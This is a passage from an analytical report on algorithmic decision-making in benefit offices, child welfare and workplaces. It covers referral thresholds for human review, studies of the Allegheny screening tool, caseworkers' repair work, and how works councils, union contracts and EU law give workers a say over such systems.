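For cases that no special rule catches, the office needs a referral threshold, the estimated probability of error above which a case goes to a person. The threshold follows from comparing two expected costs. Suppose the software's decision has a probability p of being wrong and a wrong decision costs L. Leaving the case to the software then has an expected cost of pL. A review costs c, and the reviewer makes a wrong decision with probability r, so sending the case to a person has an expected cost of c + rL. Referral is the cheaper option when

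pL > c + rL, which means p > r + c/L

If a review takes 20 minutes, the office treats the harm from a wrong decision as equal to 400 minutes, and reviewers err in 2 per cent of cases, then review is worthwhile when the software's chance of error is above a threshold of 0.02 + 20/400 = 0.07. For a case with a 10 per cent chance of error, the expected loss is 40 minutes if the software decides and 28 if a person does. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 20 minutes if the software decides and still 28 if a person does.

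The threshold can never fall below r, the reviewer's error rate, however serious the harm, because a review does no good if the reviewer is as likely to be wrong as the software. The office should measure r on referred cases, which are probably harder than average.

Suppose that 2,200 of 10,000 cases exceed the threshold. Reviewing them all would take about 733 hours, but staff have only 500, enough for 1,500 cases. If every error does the same harm, staff should review the cases with the highest probability of error. If these 1,500 all lie above 0.10 and the other 700 lie between 0.07 and 0.10, the office is in practice using a threshold of 0.10. That threshold is right if the loss from a wrong decision, L, is only 250 minutes (0.02 + 20/250 = 0.10). The manager who set the staffing level has therefore lowered L, perhaps without knowing it.

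If the remaining 700 cases have an average error probability of 8.5 per cent, the software will decide about 60 of them wrongly. Reviewers would have decided about 14 wrongly. Having them review the cases would therefore prevent about 45 errors and take 233 hours, or just over 300 minutes per error prevented. The office valued a wrong decision at 400 minutes, so by its own figures it should find the staff to do the reviews.

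Reviewing 1,500 cases properly and leaving 700 to the software would produce about 90 wrong decisions. Cutting each review to ten minutes would let staff review all 2,200 cases in the available time, but if hurried reviewers err in 6 per cent of cases, they will make 132 wrong decisions. The office could also pay the 700 applicants provisionally and check later, if it can recover mistaken payments without causing new hardship. If it leaves them in a queue instead, they will go without money while they wait.

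When the harm from an error differs between cases, staff should rank them by (p − r)L, the harm that a review can be expected to prevent. Here p is the chance of error before review, r is the chance that remains afterwards, and L is the harm an error would cause. Suppose r is 2 per cent. An application with a 12 per cent chance of error and an L of 400 scores 40. Another with a 5 per cent chance scores 60 if the office sets L at 2,000 because the applicant has no other income. Staff should review the second application first, even though the software gives it a lower chance of error.

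### When the estimates are wrong

The rule works only if p is roughly right. A model is well calibrated if about 10 in 100 of the cases it gives a 10 per cent chance of error turn out to be wrong. Suppose the software estimates 3 per cent for people who have just left psychiatric hospital, but the true figure is 15 per cent. Their cases stay below the threshold, and the expected harm is 60 minutes per case. A review would have reduced the total to 28 minutes. Overestimating p wastes reviewers' time. If the software estimates 10 per cent where the true figure is 1 per cent, each unnecessary referral may take one of the 1,500 places from somebody who needed it.

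Good overall calibration can hide a problem in a small group, just as a low overall error rate can. Suppose the software estimates a 3 per cent chance of error for each of 1,000 cases. If the true rate is 2.4 per cent for 950 of them and 15 per cent for the other 50, about 30 decisions will be wrong, as estimated. The office therefore has to check calibration for each group, as it does with error rates.

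A language model that drafts a decision may not supply a dependable probability that the draft is wrong, so the office may have to estimate one from how often caseworkers corrected earlier drafts of the same kind. Small risks can also add up when an agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, handles a case. If an agent reads a payslip, finds the rule, calculates the income, checks the household and drafts the decision, and each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. No single step would reach the 7 per cent threshold for referral, but the case as a whole should be referred if any of these errors would make the decision wrong.

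### Who sets the cost of a wrong decision

The value of L depends on whose losses count. The office might spend an hour on the complaint after a wrongful refusal. With L at 60 minutes, the threshold is about 0.35, and the software would decide cases in which it has a one in three chance of being wrong. If the applicant could lose a home because of the same refusal, the office might set L at 4,000 minutes, which gives a threshold of 0.025.

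Managers see the cost of reviews in their budgets but seldom see the harm wrongful refusals cause. Caseworkers know more about what happens to applicants, but they have an interest in the result because they do the reviews. Since applicants bear the harm, they or their advocates should take part in setting L. The group can ask how many hours of staff time it would be worth spending to prevent one wrongful refusal. Someone accountable to the public should then approve the figure and publish it, along with the threshold that staffing allows in practice.

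Clients may want to discuss what a system is for before they consider how to weigh its mistakes. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes seven workshops with 35 people, mostly parents affected by US child-protection agencies and people who worked in the system. Most participants opposed current predictive models because they expected the models to make existing problems worse. They suggested using data to evaluate the agencies, to direct help to families before any harm occurred, and to advise teachers and doctors when a report was unnecessary. The researchers recruited partly through a parents' organisation, so the participants may have been more critical than other parents.

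Child protection also needs separate values of L for unnecessary investigations and missed dangers, because a single value would treat the two errors as equally bad. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, while a missed danger can leave a child with an abusive adult.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence on how workers respond to confident errors also comes from child protection. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The tool isn't used for reports of abuse, which state law requires staff to investigate.

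The first version used county records to predict whether somebody would report the child again and whether a court would remove the child from home. Staff saw one score from 1 to 20, the higher of the two predictions for the child at greatest risk. If the removal score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report.

For about the first year and a half, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores shown and the decisions staff made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

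The tool changed which reports staff investigated but not how many. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent, while the rate for children whose correct score called for investigation by default rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Staff also used their own judgement. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. Staff had apparently noticed real signs of need that the score did not reflect.

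Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly made investigation the default, they still investigated in 57 per cent of cases, not far below the 66 per cent for all cases where investigation was the default. In the middle and lower ranges, an inflated score made little difference. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study is a limited test of what happens when a system makes large errors.

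De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did as well as they did because they could hear the call, could open the original records, which still contained the correct history, and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The advantage of that earlier experience may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the scores.

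The tool displayed only a score, without the data behind it. If it had shown its inputs, staff might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault. But the researchers also consider that staff might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Offices that give caseworkers a language model's summary of a file face the same uncertainty, so they have good reason to keep the original documents easy to access.

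The fault lasted for many months even though staff were correcting for it in individual cases. An exception log might have exposed it sooner. If several screeners had recorded that scores looked too low for families with long histories, an analyst could have compared the tool's inputs with the records.

### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Overrides can introduce a worker's prejudice as well as correct a model's error. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined this in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They compared the decisions of staff using the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every report with a score of 15 or more. The county then told them that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set, which Stapleton, Cheng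 and colleagues (2022) used to repeat the analysis in their *Extended Analysis*.

| Share of children whose reports led to an investigation | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: tool alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original data: staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Corrected data: tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
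| Corrected data: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Both sets of data show a much smaller gap when staff made the decisions, but the correction reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Their measure of accuracy was also imperfect, because it counted later removals and new reports, which depend partly on whether the county investigated.

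Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn how staff had reduced the gap. Much of what they saw was exception handling. One family had a score of 20, the maximum, mainly because of its long record with public services. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose. In another case, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The screener planned to override it because an earlier report had made a similar allegation.

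Many screeners believed the tool scored families too high if they relied on public services and too low if they used private ones. Black families in the United States have more contact with public agencies on average, so correcting these scores would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it. However, five screeners said they considered race to allow for bias in who gets reported. Colleagues also discussed difficult reports across their desks, which may have evened out individual prejudices.

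Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They asked instead whether introducing the tool had changed staff decisions. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, they found that the gap between reports involving Black and white children narrowed by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, for which investigation was the default. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, roughly half.

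The two findings are compatible, because staff with the tool may produce smaller disparities than either the tool alone or staff before they had it. The size of the improvement over earlier practice is less certain. The corrected data in the *Extended Analysis* show hardly any change, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect on disparities, although both used shorter periods. Rittenhouse and colleagues also have to assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, and two of the three researchers belonged to the team that built it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, gives their finding some support, since access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children.

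The county has changed the model several times since these decisions. In November 2018 it dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. The county's Department of Human Services states that the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The department's undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use, but explains the score as the likelihood that the child will experience harm. A screener who relies on that explanation could misread the score, because courts do not remove every child who comes to harm.

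### Repair work

The Allegheny overrides appear in the county's records because staff decisions differed from the tool's. Workers also do repair work, the often unrecorded effort of making a system's output fit the actual case.

For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years doing fieldwork at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin, observing 80 team meetings and holding 20 interviews. Caseworkers there complete a 104-item assessment of each foster child's needs and strengths. Its designers intended it to help professionals talk about a child and plan care, but the state's algorithm also uses the answers to set the level of foster care, the mental-health services and the payments to foster parents.

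One child became severely depressed every year around the winter holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The assessment covers only the previous 30 days, so it could not reflect a crisis everyone knew was coming. Caseworkers raised the scores in advance to secure the necessary support. They also changed scores when the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no places. Payments fell when a child's behaviour improved, which penalised foster parents who had done well, and caseworkers could exaggerate the child's needs to preserve a good placement.

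These edits helped individual children, but like the Danish caseworker's "sick leave" entry, they left records that would mislead a model trained on them. Not every edit was for the child's benefit. Some foster parents pressured caseworkers to score a new child high enough that the payment would match the one for the previous child.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same child-welfare system, argues that algorithms should support workers' discretion instead of replacing it. One tool at the Wisconsin agency did this. Staff used it in meetings to discuss a child's trauma and relationships, and tracked changes in the scores over time. It predicted no single outcome, and the agency paid for the training, expert advice and meeting time it required.

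If managers respond to the edited assessments by locking the scores, they will remove the workaround but not the shortage of foster homes. They could instead create a hardship category that lets caseworkers request extra support for a predictable crisis and still record the child's present condition accurately. Caseworkers will use it only if requests are quick to make and they can admit to earlier edits without punishment.

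Repair work can also be physical. For *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) spent 20 months at a US airport where a manufacturer had supplied four floor-cleaning robots free of charge and used the building to test new versions. During the pandemic, the cleaning contractor had cut its staff from 79 to about ten. The remaining cleaners had to look after the robots and cover for missing colleagues. At a morning meeting, one complained, "I can't tend to the robots all the time!" Cleaners often had to guess the robots' location and status, which one said added ten minutes to the daily routine. They also worried about the robots' safety in crowded areas and wanted better training.

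An airport that compares the robots' output with a cleaner's wages will miss those ten minutes. The benefit office can also overlook staff time when it sets its referral threshold. The time caseworkers spend on a referred case, including telephone calls and waiting for an answer from the legal specialist, belongs in c. The time they spend correcting a wrong automatic decision belongs in L. If each wrong decision takes three hours to correct and the office has not counted those hours, including them raises L from 400 to 580 minutes and lowers the threshold from 7 to about 5.4 per cent, so more cases should go to a person before the software decides.

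## What gives workers' input force: law, works councils and bargaining

Even if caseworkers show in a workshop that a person should review more cases, the manager who pays for the reviews can refuse. Whether the workshop's findings bind anyone depends on promises, laws and contracts made outside it.

Home care provides a simple example. Suppose a private company is testing software that plans its carers' visits. At a workshop, the carers discover that the software leaves five minutes between visits, although the drive often takes fifteen. They want it to use real driving times. The manager agrees that they are right about the roads but objects that each carer would then fit in fewer visits a day. The carers have five possible ways to get the change, and each gives them different powers:

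| Route | What workers can see | Can they delay the system? | Can they change it? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's promise | Whatever the manager shows them | Only if the manager agrees | Only if the manager agrees | No |
| Duty to inform and consult | The plan and its likely effects on their work | Until the consultation is over | They can propose changes, but management decides | No |
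| Works council consent, as in Germany | The plan, with help from an expert | Until there is an agreement or a ruling | Yes, on matters that need consent | Seldom for good, because a ruling can replace consent |
| Collective agreement | Whatever the agreement lists | If it requires notice or negotiation first | If it contains terms on the system | If it bans the system or a use of it |
| Employer's contract with the supplier | Records that the employer has a right to share | If the employer can postpone installation | If the supplier has to make changes | If the employer can switch the system off or leave |

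### Promises and consultation

A promise is easy for the company to make and may be enough when both sides want the same thing. If the software sends carers to a client's old address, the manager will gladly have it fixed. But changing the driving times costs money. The manager may sincerely promise to do it and then lose the argument over next year's budget, or leave the company.

Since 2002, EU law has required companies above a certain size to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. Management has to meet the representatives and give a reasoned response to their opinion, but it may reject that opinion. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system, but this duty has been postponed and gives workers even less influence than consultation does.

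The usual complaint is that workers are consulted too late. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers gain no real influence if they first hear about a system shortly before installation. By then the care company may have signed a three-year contract for software with a fixed five-minute gap, which could leave it unable to do what the carers ask, however carefully it listens.

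Management may also consult people other than those who will work under the system. The care company could consult the team leaders who supervise the carers but none of the carers who drive between clients. Research can have a similar gap. The OECD based a study of algorithmic management on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, concluded even from the managers' answers that firms' use of monitoring and evaluation tools was alarming and workers' protections were inadequate (*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*).

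### Works council consent in Germany

German law goes further on some subjects. A company needs its works council's consent to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and to set when the working day starts and ends. Courts apply the monitoring rule to any technology capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so planning software that records when each carer arrives needs consent.

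If the two sides cannot agree, either can call in a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The committee's decision then replaces the missing agreement. Until there is an agreement or a decision, the works council can ask a labour court to stop the company from using the software. The right to consent therefore mainly lets the works council delay the software, which helps it bargain. For example, a company that wants to start in March has a reason to accept realistic driving times in February.

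The works council has no comparable power over the quality of decisions about clients. If the software ranked elderly people by urgency and ranked some of them badly, the council could not withhold consent on that ground alone. Because most workplace software records who did what, the council could use its rights over monitoring to seek a wider discussion, but management could decline to discuss the ranking. German public offices have staff councils under separate laws, so caseworkers in a benefit office would have to check what those laws require. Austria and the Netherlands also require works council approval for technology that monitors employees.

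A works council has to understand a system before it can bargain over it. Since 2021, a German works council that has to assess AI no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert, and the employer pays the expert. *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recommends this right as a model for other countries, arguing that employers' own risk assessments are not enough.

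At one German telecommunications company, the works council used its rights to negotiate a framework for all digital technology. Management must consult the council before buying a new system and outline the digital measures it plans for the next two years. Management also committed to using AI to improve the working environment and to protecting workers' privacy. Such a framework is most useful before a purchase, when the council can still ask for a different product. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' initiatives in three German information and communications technology companies to find out what workers need in order to influence the adoption and use of AI tools. These settings are favourable because the councils can get advice from colleagues who build software, which a home-care company's council probably can't do.

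### How far works councils are involved

The fullest figures come from a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports interviews with managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and with works council members at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

| What works councils reported | 2024 | 2025 |
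|---|---|---|
| Management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| They had enough opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| They had taken no steps to build up their own knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| They had used the right to an outside expert | 16% | 17% |
| They disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |
| Number of companies with a specific agreement on AI | 4 | 31 |

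In 2025, 53 per cent of the works councils took part in introducing new technology and 44 per cent in monitoring its use, but only 35 per cent in planning it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack regard planning as the phase when companies make the key design decisions. They describe two worlds of co-determination. In about half of the companies, management regularly involves the works council. In the others, the council has to fight for rights the law already guarantees.

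The dispute over what counts as AI may affect whether a company has to pay for the works council's expert. If planning software counts as AI, the company has to pay. If it is "just a scheduling tool", the council has to show that it needs an expert. An agreement that names the systems it covers would avoid repeating the dispute with each purchase.

The two samples contain different companies, which may explain part of the rise in agreements on AI, but the number with a specific agreement also rose among the 160 companies that took part in both years, from 2 to 12. Still, 31 is a small number, and the survey does not measure what these agreements changed. It also covers only companies that have a works council and at least 50 employees, in industries where AI is likely to be useful. Those industries do not include health care or public administration. Companies without a works council presumably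 involve their workers less.

Companies also abandon AI for reasons unrelated to workers' rights. In 2025, 21 companies reported that they had stopped using an AI application in human resources after a pilot. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack explain that expectations were often too high and the hoped-for benefits did not appear. A works council that suspects a tool is useless may therefore do better to ask for the pilot's results than to invoke a legal right.

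### When workers have rights and still lose control

Algorithmic management can centralise knowledge and disempower workers even when management does not set out to create a surveillance regime. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2025), in *Between control and participation*, found this at a logistics company where they followed negotiations among managers, engineers, data scientists and workers. They divide algorithmic management into three phases: setting the goals, producing the data and analysing the data.

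The three phases help explain how that can happen. In the care company, the works council might negotiate a good goal, such as realistic visits, and a ban on using arrival times in appraisals. Carers would then supply the data by logging each visit on their phones. But if only the head office can analyse the logs, it will soon know more about the rounds than any carer does. When a carer objects that Tuesday's round is impossible, the planner can reply that it is feasible on average. Although she used to be the expert on her round, she would now need the company's data to argue about it. A council that bargains only over goals and privacy has no say in the last phase, when the logs are analysed. It could ask for the carers' team to receive the same analysis as the head office, and for a carer to help interpret it.

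Other German cases point to a shortage of technical capacity. The research project INCODING studied an industrial company and a delivery service, and found that neither works council could analyse and shape the technology. The industrial company's system changed the order of jobs without making the work more intense, while the delivery service's system did affect intensity. The delivery service's works council believed that managers were informally using the data to discipline workers, which management strongly denied.

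*Algorithmic Management in the Food Delivery Sector*, a detailed study of a large food-delivery company, found no evidence that the company aimed to profile and discipline individual couriers. But it found that the system was opaque and that the company knew far more about it than the couriers and their representatives did. It calls for new forms of co-determination. A works council that knows so little about a system cannot tell whether a suspicion of profiling is justified. Access to a log of who had looked up which worker's data would help it find out.

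### The OECD's experiment in three manufacturing firms

Employers often worry that consultation lowers productivity. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD laboratory experiment, carried out inside three German manufacturing firms, that tested whether this loss is unavoidable. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways meant to affect the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted one another about the design.

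The participants agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the productivity gains and improve the quality of the jobs. The experiment is useful because it shows both outcomes to the people who usually argue about them. In the care company, carers and managers might work through one simulated day with five-minute gaps between visits and another with real driving times. The managers would then see the late arrivals as well as the extra visits.

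The result is a reason to try consultation but weak evidence of what it achieves. It rests partly on the judgement of people who had just negotiated a compromise and were likely to think well of it. The experiment was also a simulation, so no manager had to meet a real delivery date with the agreed design and no worker had to live with it for a year. The sample was only three firms, all German manufacturers, where representatives are used to negotiating over technology. Milanez calls for more participants, sectors and countries to substantiate the findings. Aloisi and De Stefano are less cautious, presenting the experiment as having found that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality.

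A follow-up could count finished products and errors under both designs for several months and survey workers who had no part in the negotiation. If those workers also found their jobs better, the agreement would seem less like a compromise that suited only the people who negotiated it.

### Collective agreements in the United States

American workers have no works councils with rights like those in Germany, so their input usually gains legal force through a union contract. Private employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but if the two sides reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally impose its final offer. Some contracts also let management alone choose the technology and leave the union to bargain over the consequences. Under such a contract, the carers could negotiate pay for driving but not which software the company buys.

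Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025 about whether their contracts contained any of six kinds of terms. The second column shows how each applies to the care company.

| Contract term | What it could do for a carer |
|---|---|
| Notice before new monitoring or automated tools | She hears about the planning software before it starts |
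| An explanation of how the employer will use the data | She learns whether late arrivals count in her appraisal |
| Limits on what data the employer collects | The software cannot track her during breaks |
| Access to the data | She can compare the planned gaps with her actual drives |
| A right to correct the data | She can fix a record that shows her as late because of a wrong address |
| A right to dispute decisions based on the data | She can challenge a warning that relies on that record |

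About 38 per cent of members reported at least one of these terms. Notice was the most common, and access to data, which the carers would need to prove their case about driving times, was the least common. None of the six terms would give the carers a share in the design, so even if they could dispute every unfair warning, they might still have only five minutes between visits.

Close to half of the members did not know enough about their contract to answer, so the 38 per cent is best read as the share who know of such a term. The share whose contract has one could be higher. Some members may also be wrong about what their contract contains, because the survey did not examine the contracts. A right seldom protects members who have never heard of it, so a union that wins one also has to explain it to them.

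Members with these terms felt better able to understand and influence the technology in their jobs. The terms may have caused this, or unions strong enough to win them may give their members more say in general. Across the whole sample, most members felt they lacked meaningful input. The terms are also not concentrated where workers need them most. Members most often reported them in finance and information, construction, transport, protective services and the Postal Service, but American workers report the most exposure to automated management in other sectors.

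According to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, an OECD survey found that 67 per cent of American firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent in Europe. Stan attributes the gap to the law, which is plausible, but a comparison of countries cannot separate the effect of law from that of union strength or managers' habits.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has compared negotiations over AI in several countries. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these negotiations are more effective when workers have support for a collective voice, unions include more weakly protected workers in their strategy, and employers face limits on "exit" (escaping an agreement, for example by moving the work elsewhere). If the care company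 can hand its evening visits to an agency with no union, a good agreement for its own staff may end up covering fewer people.

### From a finding to a clause the supplier has to honour

Agreements often fail because they are vague. CEPS points out that planning software can pursue several aims at once, including workers' preferences and rest periods as well as cost. This is technically easy, but somebody still has to decide how much each aim counts. Suppose the care company's software gives every plan a score and chooses the lowest:

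score = minutes of driving + w × number of rushed visits

A visit is rushed if the gap before it is shorter than the drive. Plan A has 400 minutes of driving and six rushed visits, while plan B has 430 minutes and one. The software adds w minutes to the driving time for each rushed visit and picks the plan with the lower total. It picks plan B only if 430 + w is less than 400 + 6w, so w must be above 6. If the company promises that the software will "take rushed visits into account" and sets w at 5, it has kept its promise, but the software still picks plan A.

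The agreement could fix the weight w at a number the carers have tried out. A firm limit, under which no plan may leave less time for a drive than it takes, is easier to enforce because a carer can check it on her own roster, whereas only an analyst can check a weight. The limit needs an exception for days when too many carers are ill for any plan to meet it, and the agreement should name who may approve the exception.

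The company then has to be able to keep its word. Of the companies in the Weizenbaum survey, 61 per cent worked closely with specialised software firms on AI. An agreement between the care company and its works council binds the care company but not the supplier. Each of the carers' demands therefore needs a matching term in the supplier's contract:

| What the workers' agreement requires | What the supplier's contract has to provide |
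|---|---|
| Gaps at least as long as the drive | A setting that the company can change, or a date by which the supplier will change it |
| Checks by the works council and its expert | Their access to logs and documentation, with confidentiality where necessary |
| No new monitoring without consent | Notice of updates, with new functions switched off until the company accepts them |
| No use of arrival times in appraisals | A way to disable the reports that rank carers |
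| Suspension if the limit fails | A right to stop using the software without penalty and to take the visit data elsewhere |

Workers generally cannot enforce a contract to which they are not a party, so their own agreement has to oblige the employer to use its rights under that contract. It also has to cover updates that nobody can refuse, which are common when software runs on the supplier's computers. The carers could then insist on a new test after each update and a return to planning by hand if the test fails.

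A small care company may have little power over a supplier with thousands of customers. It has more influence before it chooses a product, when it can ask each bidder to plan a difficult week from the carers' own records. Several companies could also ask for the same terms. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to keep employers responsible for software they buy, and to make suppliers answerable for flaws too. Otherwise, the employer can blame the product, and the supplier can blame the settings the employer chose.

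Workers' input can also come after installation, as it did at the machine manufacturer in Myers's 2024 study of digital monitoring. *Algorithmic Management* cites Myers's research to show that any account of how these systems develop should include technology suppliers as well as workers and the different levels of management. It also cites Dencik and Stevens's research on automated hiring, which shows suppliers working to make their products seem legitimate. Workers know the system better after installation, but their input then helps only if the supplier still has a duty to make changes, so the contract should reserve money and time for those changes.

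### The charge that participation is token

Some critics think that participation usually serves the organisation that invites it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling pictures or correcting a system's output, often without pay or credit. In consultation, designers choose when to ask for people's views. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships in which the people affected share power. A carer who corrects driving times every evening is doing participation as work, though the company might describe it as participation as justice.

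The evidence from practice largely supports the critics. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consult people on limited questions and few give them a share in the main decisions. The review covers AI design in general, and published projects may be better than ordinary ones, since teams have little reason to write up workshops whose results were ignored. In the Weizenbaum figures, works councils took part in planning least often, which shows the same weakness in companies whose workers have legal rights.

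Limited participation still does some good. When a carer corrects an address, the next carer avoids a wasted trip, whoever decided to buy the software. But this does not answer the complaint by Sloane and colleagues, which concerns who benefits from the work and who controls the result. An employer could meet part of that complaint by paying carers for their time and saying plainly that their role is advisory.

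CEPS makes the more ambitious proposal of involving workers earlier and giving them technical support, so that they help define the problem and the criteria before developers build those into the system. It prefers this to what it calls overregulating algorithmic management. But its proposal also includes explicit obligations for developers and employers on job quality, and it relies on Germany's legal right to an expert. Without such rights, early participation would depend on the employer's goodwill. Doellgast and colleagues' findings also suggest this, since the conditions they identify concern power more than workshop technique.

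Workers can test for token participation by recording each of their proposals and management's answer. The number accepted is a poor measure by itself, because a company may accept 18 of 20 proposals and refuse the only two that cost money. Workers learn more by checking whether any proposal that management first opposed changed the system. If none did in two years, the carers have good reason to take the issue of driving times to their union or works council instead of another workshop.

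### Two European laws in December 2026

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives firmer rights to people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists among these the rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions. The directive also requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives, who may bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country has to pay the expert's reasonable fees.

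Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day, the European Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively". Human Rights Watch had called on them two days earlier to adopt the necessary laws urgently (*EU*, 2026). The delay matters because a directive works mainly through national law, and a rider in a country that has not adopted those laws can seldom rely on the directive itself against a private platform.

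The directive's coverage can seem arbitrary, because it would give these rights to a carer who gets her visits from a platform's app but not to one whose employer uses very similar software. The AI Act and data protection law provide only some of the protection the employed carer lacks. Stan reports that most of the tools firms use to sanction workers are not AI, so the AI Act may not cover them. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The care company, for example, could handle every location record lawfully and leave the five-minute gap in place.

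The Commission plans to cover ordinary employment in a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, and make employers suspend harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining to cover a system's introduction and design, because consultation alone would leave the decision with the employer.

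The Commission had not published the proposal by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its Brussels headquarters. After publication, the European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the text. EFBWW, the European federation of building and woodworkers' unions, helped organise the rally, whose main demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections. Subcontracting also matters for algorithmic management, because if the care company buys its evening visits from an agency, its works council's agreement on driving times will not normally apply to the agency's carers.

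## Effects on decision quality and trust

An employer who has to pay for workshops and wait for a works council's expert will want to know what the organisation gains. The answer depends on which of three questions a study addresses, and people often cite the answer to one as if it answered another.

| Question | Comparison that answers it | Test in the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work? | Its output against the correct answer, or against what later happened | Run the software on 1,000 old files that two reviewers have judged afresh |
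| Does a worker decide better with it? | Workers who have the system against similar workers who don't | Choose half of the teams by lot and show only them the recommendations |
| Does involving workers in its design add anything? | A system that workers helped to design against one that developers built for the same job without them | Give each version to half of the teams |

Accurate software can improve decisions only if caseworkers use it, and even when decisions improve, the design workshops may not have contributed. The Allegheny findings, for example, concern how screeners used a risk score, not how the county designed it. The best evidence on the effects of involving workers in design comes from a hospital system whose developers worked closely with nurses.

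### How nurses' records feed CONCERN

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the measurements show it, perhaps because the patient looks paler or seems slightly confused. They then check the patient more often and record more, but their colleagues rarely read these entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* contrasts this with paper charts, where a nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is an early warning system meant to show these worries to the whole care team.

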